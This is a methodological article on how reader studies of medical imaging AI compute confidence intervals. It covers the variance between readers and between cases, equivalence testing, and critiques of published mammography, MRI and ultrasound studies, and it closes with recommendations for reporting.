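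The simpler solution is to limit the claim. In the study of AI and pathologists, Olayinka states that the result applies to one fixed AI system, not to a new one, and calls for replication with several systems. A company that retrains its product after a reader study should limit its claims in the same way, because the study tested the old version.

### The average reader and most readers

A significant lead over the readers' average doesn't show that the algorithm is better than most readers. Suppose eight radiologists each have a true AUC of 0.86 and a ninth has 0.70. Their average is 0.842, so an algorithm with an AUC of 0.85 beats the average but is worse than eight of the nine.

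If readers' true AUCs follow a bell curve, the share of readers that an algorithm beats depends on its lead over the average reader divided by σ_R. With the σ_R of 0.020 estimated from the mammography data, an algorithm 0.01 above the average would beat 69% of radiologists, and one 0.02 above it would beat 84%. To beat 90%, it would need a lead of 0.026. If σ_R were 0.05, an algorithm with that lead would beat only 70%. Two studies can therefore report the same lead, with the same interval, even though their algorithms beat quite different shares of radiologists.

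It is easy to overinterpret a count of how many readers the algorithm beat. In the mammography data, at a false-alarm rate of 20%, each of the nine radiologists located a larger share of the cancers (0.65 to 0.81) than the CAD system did (0.59). If there were no real difference and the nine results were independent, the chance of all nine going the same way would be 1 in 256. But all nine comparisons involve the same algorithm and the same images, so one set of cases that was unlucky for the algorithm could have produced them all. The full analysis, which allows for this, gives a p-value of 0.042.

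The interval for the average also doesn't apply to an individual radiologist. For the AUCs, the average radiologist's advantage over the algorithm had an interval from −0.031 to 0.094. An interval for one new radiologist's advantage must also include the variance between radiologists, σ²_R, without dividing it by the number of readers, and would run from about −0.04 to 0.11. With enough readers and cases, the first interval would shrink almost to zero width, but the second would never be narrower than the real spread between radiologists.

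Some recent work targets something other than the average. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models how an AI system and a radiologist could share the reading of mammograms, and uses a single radiologist because of the potential drawbacks of averaging. This avoids a composite reader who may resemble nobody, but the size of the AI's advantage then depends on which radiologist is used. Olayinka's target, the AI's agreement with a "future reader", is still an average, although it sounds like a claim about an individual, because the method averages the predicted agreement over all possible future readers.

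With a very large group, researchers can look at the distribution of readers directly. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared one commercial algorithm with 1,258 trained readers, using 1,200 mammograms from the British screening programme. If σ_R were 0.02, the readers' part of the standard error would be about 0.0006, small enough to ignore. The algorithm's sampling error would remain, and it would shift the algorithm's position relative to all 1,258 readers at once.

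### Showing that an algorithm is about as good

The full analysis of the mammography data found no significant difference, but the radiologists could still have been better by 0.09. To conclude that an algorithm and readers perform similarly, researchers need to decide in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. If the interval is too narrow because only cases were resampled, this test can make unequal performances look similar.

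Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, ran such a test with the FDA's iMRMC software. They had trained a neural network to stand in for human readers when judging the quality of MRI reconstructions. In each trial, the network or a person saw two simulated brain images and chose the one containing a pair of dots instead of a line. The proportion of correct choices in such a task is equivalent to an AUC. Four trained readers, none of them physicians, each judged their own 160 pairs of images under four conditions. Since no two readers saw the same pairs, their case-sampling errors were independent.

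The margin was 0.1, and all four intervals were within it. Under one condition, however, the readers were right 89% of the time and the network 95%, a difference of 0.065 (interval 0.034 to 0.095). The network was therefore clearly better, with about half as many errors, but still counted as similar. Yu and colleagues call their margin relatively relaxed and justify it by the range of readers' AUCs in an earlier study, from 0.631 to 0.905. That range describes individual readers and includes sampling noise, so it only weakly supports a margin for the difference between the network and the readers' average.

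Researchers can also test whether the AI could take a person's place. *SIFTING* (2026) did this with a language model that extracts lung cancer stages from written reports. In each of 5,000 bootstrap rounds, the researchers redrew the reports, replaced one randomly chosen human annotator with the model and measured how well the panel's members agreed. They compared this with the agreement of the all-human panel, allowing a loss of up to 0.5 percentage points. The same test would work for yes-or-no readings of images, and it doesn't need a known correct answer. The interval reflects some differences between people because the replaced person varies between rounds. But it doesn't allow for how a different panel might have agreed, because it draws only on the annotators who took part.

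## How published AI studies compute their intervals

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI studies leave out the variation between readers. Dendumrongsup and colleagues found their 51 studies by looking for papers that cite the main articles on MRMC methods, so they would have missed most studies by researchers who didn't know those methods. In the review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, only two of the 34 studies gave an interval for the difference the AI made, which is the interval that matters most.

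The 34 studies were typically small, with a median of 5.5 readers and 159.5 images. The interquartile ranges were 4 to 10 readers and about 68 to 303 images. Studies of agreement between observers are typically even smaller. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of 79 such studies by Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, found a median of four observers and 47 patients. Only 12 studies justified their sample size.

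All 34 studies in the cancer review tested AI as an aid, so the relevant reader variance is the variance in how much each reader gains from AI. If these gains varied as much as the radiologists' gains from spin-echo MRI did in the study of aortic tears, a case-only interval would have about 92% coverage with six readers and 160 images. With six readers and 1,166 images, the most in the review, coverage would be about 74%.

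### Readings pooled as if they were independent

Some studies account for neither the readers nor the cases when they calculate uncertainty. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticizes a study that compared commercial AI software with 11 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of dogs and cats. The radiologists read many of the same 50 cases, which produced over 16,000 findings. The researchers compared the results with a z-test for proportions, which assumes that all the findings are independent. Findings from the same animal aren't independent, so the commentary reasonably concludes that the study probably overstated its statistical significance.

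In *Artificial intelligence based prediction of first recurrence*, 19 experts predicted the return of macular degeneration, an eye disease, in several reading sessions, including one with help from AI. The researchers pooled each session's predictions into one ROC curve and compared the sessions with DeLong's test. If the test treated each prediction as a separate patient, it did not account for the correlation between experts who judged the same eyes. The standard error for a session would then be about a third of what even a case-only bootstrap should give, assuming a correlation of 0.43 between readers' errors, as in the study of aortic tears.

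The same problem affects part of a study of intussusception in children, a condition in which one section of the bowel slides into the next. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), two residents and one pediatric radiologist judged abdominal X-rays from 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition. The readers answered yes or no, first alone and six months later with the AI's results. Their overall sensitivity without AI was 49.7% (interval 41.7% to 57.7%). A Wilson interval for 147 independent readings, three for each of the 49 children with the condition, has exactly these limits.

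The main finding about AI assistance was that specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0% (p < 0.001). The three radiologists gained 37.6, 5.5 and 4.6 percentage points, so the first-year resident accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. A t-test on the three gains, which treats the readers as random and the cases as fixed, gives an interval from −31 to 63 points for the mean gain. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the model "effectively enhanced the specificity and overall accuracy of radiologists". It adds that the less experienced benefited most, but that claim rests largely on the study's only first-year resident.

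### AUCs with only the cases redrawn

For the AUC, Lee and colleagues used a bootstrap of 1,000 rounds and DeLong's test. They don't say what the bootstrap resampled, but neither method, as they describe it, includes variance between readers. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.862, against 0.640 for the radiologists overall. Part of that gap arises because the AI gave graded scores while the radiologists answered yes or no. If the AI's scores were converted to yes or no at the researchers' cut-off, its AUC would be 0.817, against an average of 0.634 for the three radiologists. The AI would probably still lead if the analysis allowed for variation between readers.

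The effect of AI assistance is much less certain. Lee and colleagues report that the radiologists' overall AUC rose to 0.792 with the AI, a gain of 0.152 (p = 0.05). But the three radiologists' individual AUCs with the AI were 0.718, 0.667 and 0.723, which average 0.703, not 0.792. Their average gain was 0.069, less than half the reported figure, and none of the three individual gains was significant. The 0.792 may come from combining the radiologists' answers in some way.

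In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to suggest diagnoses from the written findings in brain MRI reports. Six radiologists, who read the text but not the images, made diagnoses from 500 such reports with and without the model's suggestions. With the suggestions, their AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.969 and their accuracy from 74.6% to 90.6%.

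Wang and colleagues describe a bootstrap that resamples patients, and they tested the AUC difference with DeLong's method. Neither method accounts for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of radiologists. For sensitivity and specificity, they used generalized estimating equations (GEE), a regression method for correlated data, to account for the correlation between readings by the same radiologist. This captures differences between radiologists but treats the six as independent, even though they all read the same 500 reports. The summary ROC method in *Docs are ROCs* also ignores the correlation between readers who share cases.

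The published intervals for accuracy don't fit a bootstrap of patients. The interval without the model runs from 70.2% to 78.8%, but redrawing 500 patients would give only about 70.8% to 78.4%, even if all six radiologists had given identical answers. The interval with the model is 89.6% to 91.7%, about what 3,000 independent readings would give. Redrawing the six radiologists would explain both intervals if the radiologists differed a good deal when working alone but hardly at all when they saw the same suggestions. In that case, the intervals would reflect the choice of readers but not the choice of patients, the reverse of what the methods section implies.

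### Readers and cases redrawn separately

*Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Watanabe, Lim and colleagues, 2019) used the bootstrap to account for both sources of uncertainty, but only one at a time. Seven radiologists read 122 mammography exams, 32 normal and 90 with a cancer that the original radiologists had missed. For each exam, the seven readers decided whether to recall the patient, then saw the marks of an AI system called cmAssist and could change their decision. The group's AUC rose from 0.760 to 0.815, a relative increase of 7.2%.

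Watanabe and colleagues ran one bootstrap that redrew the exams and another that redrew the radiologists, each with 10,000 rounds. The standard deviation of the relative increase was 2.71 percentage points in the exam bootstrap and 2.68 in the radiologist bootstrap. Both 99% intervals excluded zero, so the researchers reported p < 0.01 separately for variation in cases and variation in readers.

A claim about radiologists and patients in general has to allow for variation in both readers and cases. Adding the two variances gives a standard error of about 3.8 points and a 99% interval from −2.6% to 17.0%. This interval is somewhat too wide, because the sum counts twice the noise specific to a particular reader's reading of a particular case, which both bootstraps include. But that noise would have to make up more than 90% of the variance in each bootstrap for the combined result to be significant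 at the 1% level. For significance at the 5% level, it would have to make up only about 14%, which is quite plausible. The AI probably did help, but the evidence is weaker than two p-values below 0.01 suggest.

The study's AUC describes the seven radiologists voting as a committee. Each radiologist gave only a yes or no, so the researchers added up the seven answers to give every exam a score from 0 to 7. Without AI, an average radiologist in the study recalled 51% of the cancers and 22% of the normal exams, which corresponds to a single-point AUC of about 0.65. With AI, it was about 0.70. This gain is similar to the committee's, but the committee's AUC of 0.760 is higher than an average radiologist's.

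### Readers and cases analysed together

The same year, a study comparing a stand-alone AI system with 101 radiologists combined nine existing sets of mammography exams, totaling 2,652 exams. Few studies have nearly as many readers, but a small study can still use a method that accounts for variation among both readers and cases.

In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps cardiologists diagnose this narrowing of a heart valve. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with severe stenosis, with and without the AI. The researchers analysed the AUCs with the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method. The average AUC rose from 0.865 without the AI to 0.883 with it, a gain of 0.018 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.037 (p = 0.064), so they report that the AI did not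 significantly improve accuracy.

That result may have depended on the choice of method. A standard error about 5% smaller would have made the gain significant, and leaving out a modest amount of variation between cardiologists could easily have reduced it that much. The AI had flagged all 100 severe cases as high probability, so much of the uncertainty about its benefit is about how willing cardiologists are to follow it.

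Playford and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis without the one cardiologist whose accuracy fell. The average gain in AUC was then 0.028, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.047 (p = 0.005). Judging from the two averages, the excluded cardiologist's AUC had dropped by about 0.02. Removing a reader because of a poor result raises the average and reduces the spread between readers, so the interval moves up without getting wider. If one cardiologist in five reacts to the AI like this, a hospital should expect to employ some of them. The researchers label the analysis as post hoc, and the main result is the one to quote. All five cardiologists came from one department, which limits how far any random-reader interval applies to cardiologists elsewhere.

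*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* similarly uses the Obuchowski-Rockette method for the AUC, and generalized linear mixed models for sensitivity and specificity. The title reports a "modest" improvement in the AUC and no significant change in diagnostic accuracy.

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-way bootstrap to a study of voice recordings in which each reader judged only some of the cases. Before anyone had looked at the larynx, 32 clinicians tried to identify the cause of patients' hoarseness. Each judged 25 patients drawn at random from a test set of 195, then reviewed their answers with an AI assessment one to two weeks later. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, a gain of 7.0 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval from 1.7 to 13.5.

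For that interval, Hou and colleagues resampled both clinicians and patients and kept each clinician's two answers about a patient together. Their p-value (below 0.001) comes from a separate mixed-effects regression. The two results look inconsistent, since the width of the interval implies a standard error of 3.0 points and a p-value of about 0.02.

The regression has random effects for how accurate each clinician is and how difficult each patient is, but none for differences in how much the AI helps, so its p-value could be too small. The researchers also tried models that let clinicians' gains differ. The two-way bootstrap, on the other hand, exaggerates noise specific to each pairing of reader and case, and this study has a lot of that noise.

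Owen's correction for mostly empty tables is suitable here, because the study has only 800 of the 6,144 possible combinations of clinician and patient. It works like this:

1. Across the 800 pairs of answers, 99 changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong. If all the pairs were independent, the standard error of the gain would be 1.47 points.
2. The published bootstrap interval implies a standard error of 3.0 points.
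3. Subtracting twice the first variance from the second leaves 3.0² − 2 × 1.47² = 4.7, so the corrected standard error is about 2.2 points.

The interval would then run from about 2.7 to 11.3 points. This doesn't change the conclusion, but it removes much of the apparent disagreement between the interval and the p-value. Treating the 800 pairs as independent would have given an interval of 4.1 to 9.9, which is clearly too narrow. None of these calculations can separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of a second look, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge.

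### Hundreds of readers

In a comparison from British breast screening, by contrast, there were so many readers that the number of cases limited precision. Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham uses test sets that screening staff already read for quality assurance. The group compared an AI algorithm with 552 readers on 120 exams, according to *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The AI's sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 77%, while the readers averaged 90% and 76%.

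Chen called this a robust comparison because the 552 people were 68% of all readers in the national programme. That is a good argument about the readers. If they were a random sample of the programme's staff, testing so many would reduce the reader term by about two thirds, because only the untested 32% would remain uncertain. But the exams included only 70 breasts with cancer, so the AI's sensitivity has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which testing more readers would not reduce.

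The group's later study, by Taib and colleagues, had 1,258 readers and ten test sets of 60 patients each. The AI's AUC was 0.942, and the readers' average was 0.878. The researchers compared the two within each test set using a z-test, then combined the ten results, which gave a p-value below 0.01. They counted each breast separately, 1,200 in all. Two breasts of the same woman are not fully independent, so a bootstrap would be safer if it resampled the 600 women instead of the breasts.

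Taib and colleagues' interval for sensitivity is probably too wide, whereas most in this field are too narrow. They turned the readers' average into one imaginary reader who found 278 of 318 cancerous breasts, and compared this with the AI's 282. The odds ratio for missing a cancer was 0.89, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.43. This calculation tends to make the interval too wide in two ways. It treats the average of hundreds of people as if it had as much chance error as one person's result, and it ignores the fact that the AI and the readers saw the same breasts, which cancels some of the error in the comparison.

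### What regulators and checklists ask for

The FDA's 2022 guidance recommends that intervals account for both readers and cases in the evidence manufacturers submit to the agency. Many academic studies never go through FDA review. The guidance also endorses collecting both a graded score and a recall decision from each reader, according to *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*.

The tools reviewers use to assess published studies can easily miss the problem. The review of 34 cancer studies used QUADAS-C, a tool for judging the risk of bias in comparisons of diagnostic tests. It covers four areas: patient selection, the tests, the reference standard, and the study's flow and timing. Half the studies raised concerns, mainly about the order in which radiologists read with and without AI. A study could pass in all four areas and still have an interval that is far too narrow, because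 the tool judges bias, not precision.

The review also used CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging. The studies scored worst on describing how the AI was trained, which matters for judging an algorithm but has little to do with uncertainty about readers. Lee and colleagues followed STROBE, a guideline for observational studies in epidemiology that was not designed for reader studies. A study can therefore follow a checklist without allowing for the choice of readers.

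Poor reporting also affects later research. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI for finding lung nodules on CT, included only studies in which the same readers interpreted the same scans with and without AI. None reported the paired data or the within-reader correlations needed to combine the results properly. The reviewers warn that their intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

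### When to add readers and when to add cases

A team planning a fully crossed study can decide whether to add readers or cases by comparing the reader term, σ²_R/J, with Cov2. Doubling the readers halves σ²_R/J, and doubling the cases halves Cov2. Either choice doubles the number of readings and halves the noise specific to one reader and one case. Adding readers therefore helps more if σ²_R/J is larger than Cov2, and adding cases helps more if it is smaller. For a study of readers with and without AI, the comparison is between σ²_τR/J and Cov2 − Cov3.

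The estimates from the study of aortic tears give these standard errors for an AUC difference between two modalities:

| Starting point | Standard error | With twice the readers | With twice the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 readers, 160 cases | 0.0173 | 0.0150 | 0.0135 |
| 6 readers, 1,200 cases | 0.0099 | 0.0077 | 0.0091 |

A study of about the median size in the cancer review should therefore add cases before readers. With six readers, adding readers becomes more useful than adding cases at about 360 cases. When an algorithm works alone, that point comes at over 4,000 cases in Karssemeijer's mammography data.

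These thresholds depend on variance estimates that a team may not have. A pilot study or published variance components from a similar task can provide rough estimates, and it is sensible to repeat the calculation with twice the reader variance. A study with only two or three readers should add more, whatever the calculation shows, if it aims at a general conclusion.

The AUC's precision depends on both the number of diseased cases and the number of normal cases, so adding more of the scarcer type usually improves it most. The cmAssist study had 90 cancers and only 32 normal exams. More normal exams would have been useful and easy to find.

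If readers' time is the main constraint, researchers can divide the cases among the readers. In the study by Hou and colleagues, each of the 32 clinicians judged only 25 patients, but together they covered 192.

### What the methods section should state

Many of the uncertainties above would disappear if researchers added a few sentences to their methods:

- **What the analysis treats as random.** "We used 1,000 bootstrap samples" is not enough. The authors should state whether each round redrew readers, patients, images or individual readings, and whether it kept a patient's images together.
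- **Who read what.** This means the numbers of readers, diseased cases and normal cases, and whether every reader read every case under every condition.
- **How the readers' overall result was calculated.** An average of individual AUCs, the AUC of a committee vote and the AUC of pooled scores can differ widely, as the intussusception and cmAssist studies show.
- **The interval for the difference.** Separate intervals for the AI and the readers, or for readers with and without AI, don't show how much of the error cancels.
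- **Which readers the conclusion covers, and who dropped out.** The authors should explain how they recruited the readers and report any exclusions, with the result for everyone first.

Each reader's results should also be in the paper or its supplement, preferably with the estimated variance components. Other researchers could then use these to plan new studies, or to recalculate the interval if they disagree with the method.

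In a study with six radiologists, the bootstrap could be described in two sentences: "In each of 5,000 rounds, we resampled the six radiologists and, separately, the patients with cancer and those without, keeping all readings under both conditions. The interval is for the average gain in AUC among radiologists like these."
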